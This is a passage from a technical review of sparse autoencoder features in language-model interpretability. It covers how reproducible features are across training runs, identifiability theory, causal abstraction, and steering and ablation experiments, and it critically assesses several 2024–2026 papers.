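When runs shared a starting point, ordinary SAEs agreed more closely with each other than archetypal ones did, and they reconstructed the activations better. In another test on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts. The distance between runs, this time measured by nearest neighbours, fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. For ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. The archetypal constraint seems to slow convergence, at least in the one layer of Pythia and with the settings they tested. Brzozowski and Chung recommend plotting the distance throughout training, because agreement is evidence that the data bring runs together only if the runs started apart.

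Wang and colleagues found something similar with their ordered SAEs, which learn to reconstruct each activation from only the first n features, for many values of n. This training keeps the features in a fixed order. Two runs that started from the same seed but used different text datasets had an average similarity of 0.8, and their features were in almost the same order. But the later features had hardly changed from their initial values.

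With different seeds, the ordering improved agreement between runs for only part of the dictionary. On simulated data, it raised the average similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66. A comparable method, the Matryoshka SAE, orders a few nested groups of features instead of individual ones. On Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 features, ordered SAEs agreed more than Matryoshka SAEs on the early features but less over the whole dictionary. The advantage ended somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. On Pythia-70M, the advantage over one version of the Matryoshka SAE ended after about 128 features.

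*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) instead forces the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors to be exactly 1. In an ordinary SAE, these two vectors can be almost perpendicular, and features like this tend to be hard to interpret and missing from other runs. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 features, the constraint made the dictionaries from different runs more similar, and the improvement appeared early in training. It also almost eliminated dead features, which make up about 20 per cent of a small SAE with an L1 penalty. That should improve agreement by itself, since a feature that never activates has little chance to learn from the data.

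Gerasimov and colleagues combined the results of many runs instead of changing the training method. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and estimated how often each remaining feature reappears. They then built new SAEs with 16,384 features from the pool and trained them briefly. Choosing the features that reappear most often naturally gives a more reproducible dictionary, and it still reconstructed well, with explained variance close to that of an ordinary SAE. Dictionaries built from the features that reappear least often did much worse, and randomly chosen ones fell in between.

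This remedy takes a lot of compute because it requires training all the source SAEs first, although a modest number is enough. The result is also not entirely stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues continued to train a dictionary of highly reproducible features, some of the features changed into less reproducible ones. Evidently, directions that other runs rarely find can still help reduce the error.

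## What it would mean for a feature to be a causal factor of a trained model

A feature can reappear in every training run and still play no part in how the language model works. Whether a feature counts as a causal factor depends on the meaning of the phrase, which researchers use in two senses. A causal factor can be a cause of the text that the model reads, or a variable that the model uses to compute its output from that text.

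### Causes of the text and variables in the computation

A single causal model of restaurant reviews, described in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the difference. The food, service and noise at a real meal affect the words of a review, the words determine a network's activations, and the activations determine the star rating it predicts. If we drop every variable except the food and the predicted rating, one arrow remains, from food to rating.

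That arrow can be real even if the network has no internal variable for food. The network might only count the review's positive words, whether they describe the soup or the waiter, and better food would still raise the predicted rating. Conversely, a network could use an internal variable that corresponds to nothing in the restaurant, such as the number of words since the last full stop.

The theorems about shifts and before-and-after pairs recover variables that generate the observations, which are causal factors in the first sense. Someone who claims that an SAE feature controls a model's behaviour means a causal factor in the second sense. Much less is hidden in a trained network than in a cell or a river valley. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and we can measure and change any activation exactly. We still lack a set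 of coordinates in which a person can follow the computation.

SAE training does not optimize for such coordinates. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) observes that the training objective depends only on the activations of one layer, not on the layers that produce or use them. If we keep the first ten layers of a model and replace the rest, the activations at layer ten stay the same, and so does any SAE trained on them, but the later layers may now use quite different directions. Good reconstruction and sparsity therefore can't establish that a feature is a causal factor in the second sense.

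Adding causal effects between the features doesn't solve this. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues model each token's activation as a linear mixture of latent variables that affect one another, both within the token and at later tokens. Under their general assumptions, the mixing matrix is identifiable only up to an invertible map, because it can absorb the effects within a token. To identify the individual variables, they add a sparsity constraint and assume that each variable either affects no other within the token or affects at least one that no other variable affects. They also need the activations to have at least as many dimensions as there are latent variables.

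But these arrows must summarise regularities that come from the text or from earlier layers, because they can't be steps in the computation at the layer they describe. In a standard transformer, a token's activation at layer ten depends on other tokens only through earlier layers, so changing one token's activation at layer ten doesn't change the layer-ten activations of later tokens.

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, make a more modest claim. They define a concept as a weighted sum a·z of latent variables z and use filtered data sets, such as one containing only images of dark red objects. The density of the filtered data divided by the density of all the data depends only on a·z. Under mild conditions, n + 2 data sets identify n such concepts up to scale and an added constant, even if there are far more latent variables than concepts. Rajendran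 and colleagues say they do not take z to be the mechanism that generated the data. Filtering for redness also changes whatever is correlated with redness, so we can use their result to measure a concept but not to learn what it causes.

### Comparing the premises

Steering looks like a shift intervention because it adds a constant vector to an activation and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The table compares the premises of the theorems about single shifts with what happens when a researcher steers with an SAE feature.

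| Premise of the shift theorems | Steering with an SAE feature |
|---|---|
| The shift's direction is unknown, and the learner infers it from the data | The researcher chooses the direction |
| Each shift targets one latent variable | True by definition in the dictionary that supplied the direction, but often false in another dictionary |
| The shifts reach every latent variable | They can reach every dimension of the activation, but nobody knows whether the dictionary contains every variable |
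| The mixing function is invertible | False if there are more features than dimensions |
| All other causal equations stay the same | True, because the weights do not change |

The first premise matters most. With linear mixing, the change in the mean observation reveals an unknown total-effect direction. At the steered layer, this change is just the vector the researcher added. At a later layer, the change does provide new information about how the layers in between transformed that vector, but it doesn't show whether the vector was the right one to add.

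Whether a shift has a single target depends on the dictionary too. In the earlier example of "animal" (a) and "dog" (d), adding a + d to an activation changes two features of the true dictionary but only one feature of the rival dictionary, which contains a + d as one direction. If a dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, as with east, north and north-east, the targets can be ambiguous even within that dictionary. Ordinary activations may have a unique sparse code that resolves the ambiguity, but a steered activation may have no sparse code.

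The last premise holds more exactly here than in any experiment on cells. Still, a large steering vector can move the activation far from anything real text produces. The later layers would compute the same function, but they may do so through pathways the model doesn't ordinarily use.

### Why steering alone cannot select a dictionary

Let F be the function that the model computes from the steered layer onwards. If we add a vector v to an activation h, the effect on the output is

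E(h, v) = F(h + v) − F(h)

The dictionary doesn't appear in this equation. If v is a single direction in one dictionary and a combination of three directions in another, steering with v has the same effect in both cases. Even if we could add every possible vector to every possible activation, we would learn only F, which we can already compute from the weights. We therefore learn about directions from steering, but we need another criterion to prefer one dictionary to another.

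Researchers often set a feature's weight to a fixed value c instead of adding a fixed vector. The change to the activation is then (c − zᵢ(h))dᵢ, where dᵢ is the feature's direction and zᵢ(h) is its original weight. This change depends on the encoder, so the experiment tests more of the feature. A feature with a useful direction that is active on the wrong inputs would do badly. But for each input, the experiment still amounts to adding a vector, and the result is still a value of F. To compare two dictionaries by their results, we still have to say which results a good dictionary should give.

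Steering can at least rule out some candidates. If adding a direction never changes any output, at any strength and on any input, later layers do not use it. But this test is not very selective, because if F is continuous, directions close to an effective one will usually have an effect too.

Joshi and colleagues' position paper on causality in interpretability describes successful steering as evidence of a "control handle". Claiming that the model has an honesty variable would also require showing that the model uses the steering direction to represent honesty in its ordinary computation. The steering vector may combine several concepts, and other vectors may work equally well.

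They recommend stating three things before making such a claim. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. The intervention class contains the changes we would have to make to measure it. The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that the evidence can't tell apart. They also sort evidence into three rungs, which they illustrate with a model's refusals:

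- Association: do certain activations predict refusal?
- Intervention: does changing these activations change how often the model refuses?
- Counterfactual: for a particular prompt that the model answered, would a particular change have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That figure depends partly on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes".

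They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for an exactly specified change to a network, because we can rerun the model with the same prompt and random choices but a changed activation, which nobody can do with a patient. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. Many changes to an activation might count as making the model more honest while leaving everything else the same, and without the right coordinates we don't know which one to try.

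### Specific effects and effects that add up

A natural criterion is that each feature should change one aspect of the output and leave the others alone. Suppose the activation has two dimensions, and the later layers compute a score for French and a score for politeness:

French = h₁

Politeness = h₁ + h₂

Adding (1, 0) raises both scores, adding (1, −1) raises only the French score, and adding (0, 1) raises only the politeness score, so the criterion selects (1, −1) and (0, 1). Suppose we replace the politeness score with politeness relative to what is usual in French, calculated as the politeness score minus the French score. This difference equals h₂, so the criterion now selects (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the model hasn't changed. Specificity can select directions only after we have decided which outputs to measure.

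Another possible criterion is that the effects of different features should add up. This criterion can't help if F is linear, because then all effects add up. If F is nonlinear, it rules out some directions. Suppose a single output is y = h₁h₂, and start from h = 0. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone has no effect, but adding both raises y to 1. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) meet the criterion, because their separate effects are 1 and −1 and their combined effect is 0. But (2, 1) and (2, −1) also meet it, as do infinitely many other pairs.

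A second output can resolve this. If the model also computes h₁² + h₂², adding (2, 1) or (2, −1) alone changes this output by 5, but adding both changes it by 16. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1), up to order and scale, have effects that add up for both outputs at every starting point. So combined interventions can identify directions if there are enough different outputs, much as several populations can identify latent variables that a single population cannot.

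The criterion still assumes that the model uses its variables independently of each other, which may be false. A model that multiplies two variables h₁ and h₂ would fail the criterion even when it is applied to h₁ and h₂ themselves. Joshi and colleagues list the conditions under which steering effects are additive as an open question.

### Sparse effects on behaviour

In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues select directions by assuming that changing one concept is sometimes enough to change the model's behaviour. In their example, a model reads short biographies and judges whether each person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for doctors and lawyers and no for painters and teachers. For medium-income occupations, it is more likely to answer yes for men than for women. Its behaviour therefore falls into four classes, and two concepts, occupation and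 gender, explain them.

A concept differentiates two classes if changing its value alone can turn a member of one class into a member of the other, while changing any other single concept never does. For example, gender differentiates men from women in medium-income occupations, and occupation differentiates high earners from low earners. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept differentiates some pair of classes, and that the probability of class c is proportional to exp(w_c·z), where z lists the concepts and w_c is a vector of weights for that class.

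Their method trains an encoder with two objectives:

1. Compress the activation into a few numbers from which a log-linear classifier can predict the behaviour class. They prove that this determines the concepts up to an affine map.
2. For each pair of classes, guess a shift in just one of these numbers, and require that some text in one class differs from some text in the other by exactly that shift. They prove, by adapting the argument of Ahuja and colleagues about pushed balls, that the concepts are then identifiable up to permutation and scaling.

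The second requirement looks too weak when concepts vary continuously, because it needs only one suitable pair of texts for each pair of classes. If two classes occupy neighbouring regions, slightly rotated axes can also satisfy it, using texts close to the border. The argument is more convincing when each concept takes only a few values, as in the salary example. The method still worked well in simulations with normally distributed concepts, with an MCC of 0.89 to 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for two methods without the second objective.

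On activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the method recovered gender and occupation with an MCC of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the two SAE features that best predicted the behaviour class. But the behaviour was simulated from the gender and occupation labels, not taken from Llama's own answers. The result shows that the method can find these properties of the text in the activations. They are causal factors in the first sense, but the test doesn't show whether Llama uses them.

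A case study on refusals did use Llama's own behaviour. The two learned numbers seemed to correspond to a prompt's harmfulness and topic, but there were no true concepts to compare them with. Goyal and colleagues did not change an activation and observe the effect on Llama in either test. They replaced concept values only in the hypothetical model of behaviour. They also acknowledge that their sparsity assumption is hard to verify.

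### Testing a feature as part of an algorithm

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about the whole algorithm a network runs. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with named variables, and a map from the network's activations to their values. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network. Geiger and colleagues use this idea to define in common terms what many interpretability methods test, including ablation and steering.

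The usual test is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, save the part of the activation that supposedly holds a variable, and insert it while the network processes another input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which the network receives four objects and must output whether "Are the first two equal?" and "Are the last two equal?" have the same answer.

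| Run | First two equal? | Last two equal? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, B, C | Yes | No | No |
| A, B, C, C | No | Yes | No |
| First run, with the first answer from the second run | No | No | Yes |

The network outputs "no" for both original inputs. If it computes the two answers separately, and we have found where it stores the first one, the exchange should change its output to "yes". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges that produce the predicted result.

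This test is stricter than ordinary steering because the hypothesis predicts the exact output. The inserted value also comes from a real input, although the combination may still be unusual. A direction that passes has a role in a stated algorithm, which is a clearer meaning of "causal factor" than having some effect on the output.

Networks rarely store a variable in its own set of neurons, so researchers apply an invertible map φ to the activation, exchange some of the resulting coordinates, and then invert the map. In distributed alignment search, they train φ to make these exchanges succeed, usually restricting it to rotations and reflections.

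If φ can be any invertible function, the test becomes trivial, because Sutter and colleagues prove that almost any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs give different activations at every layer, and that for each output, every layer has some activation that can produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. These conditions are plausible for language models.

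We can think of each activation as a serial number for the input that produced it. A sufficiently complicated φ can look up the input and arrange the coordinates so that every exchange leads to an activation with the desired output. φ then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

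Their experiments show that such a map can be easy to learn. In one task, a model reads a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and must continue with "Juana". With a nonlinear φ, they reached 100 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a linear map, only a fully trained model came close to that accuracy. But complicated maps don't always succeed. In the task with four objects, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first object, probably because the maps were still too small.

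An SAE learns its dictionary before anyone proposes an algorithm, so training can't adjust the dictionary's directions to fit that algorithm. An SAE feature that passes an interchange test is therefore better evidence than a flexible map trained to pass it, although another dictionary might also pass.

Many explanations can also fit a network when the maps are simple. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each subnetwork could be interpreted as a sequence of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. They also used interchange interventions to test two different algorithms and found 159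 perfect ways to map them onto the network, with at least one for each algorithm.

The problem got worse in larger networks. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations of subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. XOR has only four possible inputs, so its behaviour rules out few explanations of how a network computes it. A language model's behaviour is much richer and should rule out more, but the model also has many more components from which to build explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears there.

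### What spectral identifiability establishes

Dhor and Chen look for a property of the computation that stays the same in all coordinates. They treat a model's layers as steps in time. Let x be a token's activation at one layer, x′ its activation at the next, and u what the attention mechanism adds from other tokens. They choose a list Ψ of N functions of the activation and assume that passing through the layer acts linearly on them:

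Ψ(x′) = AΨ(x) + Bu

If we replace Ψ with TΨ for any invertible matrix T, A becomes TAT⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. The linear mixing that makes individual features ambiguous therefore leaves the eigenvalues, or spectrum, unchanged. An eigenvalue of 1.1 means that some combination of the functions grows by 10 per cent from one layer to the next, apart from what attention adds.

The main theorem makes three assumptions:

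- The functions in Ψ are closed under the layer. Passing any of them through it gives a combination of the same functions.
- The attention inputs vary in every direction.
- The eigenvalues are separated by some minimum gap.

It also requires the functions to be uncorrelated with the attention inputs, and excludes very heavy-tailed data. Under these assumptions, the estimated eigenvalues approach the true ones, up to order, with an error that shrinks as 1/√M, where M is the number of samples. The eigenvectors are also identifiable. Dhor and Chen later remove the third assumption for the eigenvalues, but not for the eigenvectors. For GPT-2 small, this reduces the number of samples the theorem requires from about 6 × 10¹⁶ to 10⁷. Their experiments used between 10⁵ and 10⁶ samples, and the error shrank at the predicted rate on one of the three models, Qwen3-8B-Base.

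The spectrum can still change with the choice of Ψ, and the functions used in practice are only approximately closed. The requirement about attention inputs also fails, because their strongest correlation with the functions was 0.82 to 0.96 across the three models. When Dhor and Chen removed this dependence statistically, the eigenvalues changed five to nine times as much as they did between two halves of the data, so the two ways of treating attention give different quantities.

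Even a perfectly determined spectrum does not give us a dictionary of concepts. The eigenvectors predicted the effects of ablations on the task with Juana and Kristi better than random directions did, but worse than principal components did. Dhor and Chen conclude that the objects we can identify differ from those we can interpret.

They also attribute the instability of SAEs to an objective that ignores how layers transform activations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hillar and Sommer's theorem guarantees a unique sparse dictionary without referring to any other layer. A penalty that encourages SAE features to be closed under the layer brought the spectra from two halves of the data 41 per cent closer together, but this tests the spectrum rather than the individual features.

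### Whether usefulness requires uniqueness

Perhaps none of this matters if features are useful. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues (2025) hold that researchers should judge a method by its results on measurable tasks where success would mean progress towards their real goal. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar position, which accepts several incompatible explanations as long as each helps us predict or control the model. They point to Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions.

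The theory of shifts partly supports this view, because rotated latent variables can predict the effects of combined perturbations as well as the true ones do.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would do equally well on the test but fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers, built on SAE features, that stopped working when the data changed. A feature can be useful without being unique, as long as all the explanations compatible with the evidence agree about the cases in which we want to use it. A good test score doesn't guarantee that they agree.

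How precisely the variables must be identified therefore depends on the use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that identifying them up to an affine map is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, because the map preserves whether a flat boundary can separate the two classes. For steering, identifying a subspace that contains a group of related concepts may be enough. Editing a single piece of knowledge would require identifying the individual variable, since changing a mixture would alter other knowledge too. They leave open which of these guarantees are sufficient in practice.

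## What steering and ablation experiments show about features

Researchers test an SAE feature by steering with it or deleting it (ablation) and observing how the output changes. Such experiments can support claims of different strength. The weakest is that the direction affects the output. A stronger claim is that the effect is specific, so that a "French" feature changes the language and little else. The strongest is that the model itself uses the feature as a variable in its computation. Joshi and colleagues point out that even the weakest claim covers only the prompts tested. A change to the activations that makes a model refuse more often on those prompts may fail against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training).

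### Steering towards a concept

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures how well a method makes a model include a given concept in its answers. For example, a researcher might ask the model for a poem while steering it towards baseball. GPT-4o then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues found that SAE features did worse than simple baselines, and that asking the model to include the concept worked best.

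*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that features steer much better when they are better chosen. Wu and colleagues had relied on feature labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features of Gemma-2-9B using Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. They looked for features active on many tokens in posts with a particular tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They also required a minimum "output score", which estimates how well a feature can steer, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

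Features from several sites then scored about as well as LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of extra weights) had in *AxBench*, but still below prompting. Steering with 100 random features under their Neuronpedia labels gave scores about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported.

The LoRA score comes from the concepts in the original benchmark, so it isn't directly comparable with the new features' score. The Stack Exchange topics may be easier, since prompting also did better with them. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the best steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. Still, judged only on whether the concept appeared in the answer, the new features came close to prompting and the random ones did not, so the labels do seem to be better.

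Jørgensen and Hansen also found that steering got only slightly worse when they dropped the output score and chose features purely by where they were active. So, at least among the best matches, a feature that responds to a topic often makes the model write about it too. This is surprising given an earlier finding by Arad and colleagues, cited in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that the features that detect a concept in the input barely overlap with those that control it in the output.

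This is good evidence that these directions have the expected effect. We learn little from it about the other features in a dictionary of 131,000, or about side effects that don't make an answer less fluent or relevant. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model.

### Deleting a feature

A steering effect doesn't show that the model normally relies on the feature. Deleting the feature tests this more directly. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single token, because it is clear what such a feature should represent.

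They selected features whose direction was close to one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. Wherever such a feature was active in ordinary web text, they subtracted its contribution from the activation and measured the change in the token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability. For comparison, they deleted other features of the same SAE with similar activation strength. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, deleting the single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than deleting the others in 178 of 208 layers.

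| Model | SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Layers where deletion affects a later layer | Features whose token roughly keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68% |
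| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 96% |

The last column gives the share of features whose token's rank no more than about doubles after the deletion. The rank is the token's position among the candidates for the next token, as read directly from the same layer.

The effect also depends on depth. For Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the average drop was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last quarter. Early deletions, however, did more damage to later layers. On the two smaller Gemma models, their total downstream effect was 4 to 16 times that of late deletions, perhaps partly because more layers came after them.

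"Necessary" is a strong word for most of these features, because a statistically significant drop can still be small. For nouns, the most common type of token, the average drop was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the token by about 6 per cent. For numbers it was 0.522, which lowers the odds by about 41 per cent.

Part of the drop may also come from how Cho and colleagues selected the features. A Gemma model computes a token's logit by comparing the final activation with the same embedding that represents the token at the input. If we subtract a direction close to this embedding, the logit falls even if no layer uses the feature. This would affect late layers most, because little computation remains between the subtraction and the output. Cho and colleagues controlled for this by comparing against features equally aligned with an embedding. The difference remained significant in eight of the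 nine cases, so selection doesn't explain the whole drop.

The logit may also be the wrong thing to measure. A feature for "dog" is active where "dog" has just appeared, but the logits at that position are for the next token. The test therefore mostly measures how likely the model is to write "dog" again. A feature could be essential for passing on the word's meaning and still have little effect on that likelihood.

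Cho and colleagues conclude that a feature's causal role depends on the SAE family. Comparing Llama Scope with the others is weak evidence for this, because no model in the table has both Llama Scope and another family. The two SAEs for Gemma-3-1B are a cleaner comparison, with significant drops in 9 of 26 layers for one and 18 of 25 for the other. The activation function doesn't seem to explain the difference. When Cho and colleagues matched features for the same tokens, deleting BatchTopK features did more damage than deleting Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features. But when they changed only the activation function on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU features mattered more than TopK features.

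Ablation results like these depend on both the model and the SAE. If one SAE represents a word with one direction and another uses several, deleting one feature removes more of the information about the word in the first case, even though the model is the same.

### Effects on other concepts

To test whether steering is specific, we need to measure the concepts it should leave unchanged. Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of SAE, including the Sparse Shift Autoencoder (SSAE), on activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

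The features separated the concepts well by correlational measures. Most features carried information about only one concept. Each concept was spread over several features, though, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

Steering gave different results. For each value of a concept, such as past tense, Mueller and colleagues set the feature that correlated best with that value to five times the feature's maximum activation. They then used linear classifiers on the model's last layer to measure how much the log-odds of every value changed. A feature's selectivity is its effect on the intended value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all other concepts. Independence is the same effect divided by the sum of the effects that features for other concepts have on the intended value. The table gives the averages for SAEs trained on data in which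 the concepts were almost uncorrelated.

| SAE | Pythia: selectivity | Pythia: independence | Gemma: selectivity | Gemma: independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. But each feature has seven to nine unintended values, so the intended value changes roughly two to seven times as much as a typical unintended one. The features are therefore partly specific, which correlations alone would not have shown. Setting a feature to five times its maximum is an extreme intervention, and gentler steering may be more selective.

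The SSAE does no better here than a TopK SAE, even though it has an identifiability theorem and its correlations with the true concepts held up well in these experiments. This result is consistent with the theorem, which is about finding concept directions in the activations. A correctly identified direction can still affect several outputs if later layers use the concept for several purposes.

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case. They infer that the features act on separate subspaces. But the effects of any two directions would roughly add if the later layers responded almost linearly, so pairs of random directions would be a useful control. The result still lets us estimate the effect of a new combination from features tested one at a time.

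### Random features and random models

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much SAEs benefit from learning their features. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which some parts stayed random. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values. A "soft-frozen" version let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting point was at least 0.8. A third fixed the encoder at random values.

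One test of features comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang and colleagues for editing facts. The researcher replaces the values of selected features for "Paris" with their values for "Tokyo". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

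| BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Fact-editing score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Up to 0.78 |
| Random encoder | 0.63 |
| Random decoder | 0.57–0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that this test can't distinguish learned features from random ones. The soft-frozen version is poor evidence for that, because its cosine limit of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts perpendicular to a useful one can therefore learn a good deal, reaching a cosine of 0.6 with it.

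The version with a random decoder is a better control, and it does clearly worse than the trained SAE. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5 by definition, because it would preserve all the other facts. The trained SAE scores 0.22 to 0.24 above that baseline, and the random decoder only 0.07 to 0.12 above it.

Random directions can work because the test evaluates features in sets. Korznikov and colleagues train a mask to select which features to replace, and 73,728 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions give it many combinations to choose from. A good score shows that some set of features can make the edit, but not that any one of them is a unit of the computation. Huang and colleagues add that the method describes the model less faithfully when the SAE's reconstruction error is larger.

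Clear descriptions are even weaker evidence. In the version with a random encoder, training can't change which direction each feature detects, yet about 30 per cent of the features scored above 0.7 on an automated test of interpretability. Heap, Lawson and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). Across many Pythia sizes, SAEs trained on random models often had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores to SAEs trained on trained models. Even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so an SAE can find features that respond to recognizable kinds of text. Agreement between runs seems to distinguish trained models from random ones better, since few features of a random GPT-2 reappeared with new seeds.

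Korznikov and colleagues also tested four kinds of SAE on synthetic data with 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE found 99.9 per cent of them. The other three kinds explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the directions; the BatchTopK SAE found three. When some directions were much rarer than others, the TopK SAE found only 43 per cent of them.

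### Whether many steering vectors are equivalent

The experiments so far took a direction from an SAE and measured its effects. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a steering vector can never be uniquely identified from behaviour, because infinitely many others have the same effect.

Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation at the steered layer, for a prompt x. If we add a small multiple αv of a steering vector v, the logits change by approximately αJ(x)v. The null space of J(x) contains the vectors v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0. For any such vector,

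J(x)(v + v₀) = J(x)v

so to first order, v and v + v₀ have the same effect. We can add any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but the argument requires a single non-zero v₀ that works for every prompt. J(x) has one row per vocabulary token and one column per activation dimension, which for Llama-3.1-8B is about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. A matrix of this shape can have rank 4,096, in which case its null space contains only zero. The stated assumptions don't rule this out, because they require only a rank of at least 1.

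Llama has about one null direction for each prompt. It rescales the final activation to a standard size before computing the logits, so lengthening that activation has almost no effect on them. But the middle-layer change that lengthens the final activation generally differs from prompt to prompt. In a two-dimensional example with J(x₁) = (1, 0) and J(x₂) = (0, 1), each prompt has a line of null vectors, but only the zero vector is null for both.

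Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that prompts share a large null space, meaning a set of directions along which changing the activations doesn't affect the output. To estimate its size, they measured how activations varied across 200 prompts, and found between 57 and 63 effective dimensions in Llama and between 116 and 139 in Qwen2.5-3B. They treat the remaining dimensions as the null space. But changing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could still have a large effect on the output, and activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 dimensions. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the low-variance directions match the null space.

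Their main experiment doesn't measure the null space either. For each of five traits, such as formality and politeness, they computed v as the average difference between activations for 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then steered with v and with v + u, where u is a random vector of length 1 perpendicular to v, and used classifiers to score the answers to 100 new prompts. They compared the scores using Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Researchers often regard values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the average size of d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Two independent samples of 100 scores from the same distribution would give about 0.11 on average, so adding u had hardly any detectable effect on the traits.

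There are at least three explanations that don't involve a null space:

- **The added vector may be too short to matter.** Venkatesh and Kurapath did not rescale v to length 1, and they do not report its length. If v is 10 units long, adding u turns it by less than 6 degrees and lengthens it by half a per cent.
- **A trait score is sensitive to very few directions.** To first order, steering changes the score for one prompt by αg·v, where g is the gradient of the score. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/64 along g. It could change the logits a great deal and still leave the formality score alone.
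- **Steering itself may have been weak.** Venkatesh and Kurapath plot scores for strengths from 0 to 3 and state that steering reliably works, but they give no effect size for steering against no steering. If v barely changes a trait, v and v + u will get similar scores whatever u does.

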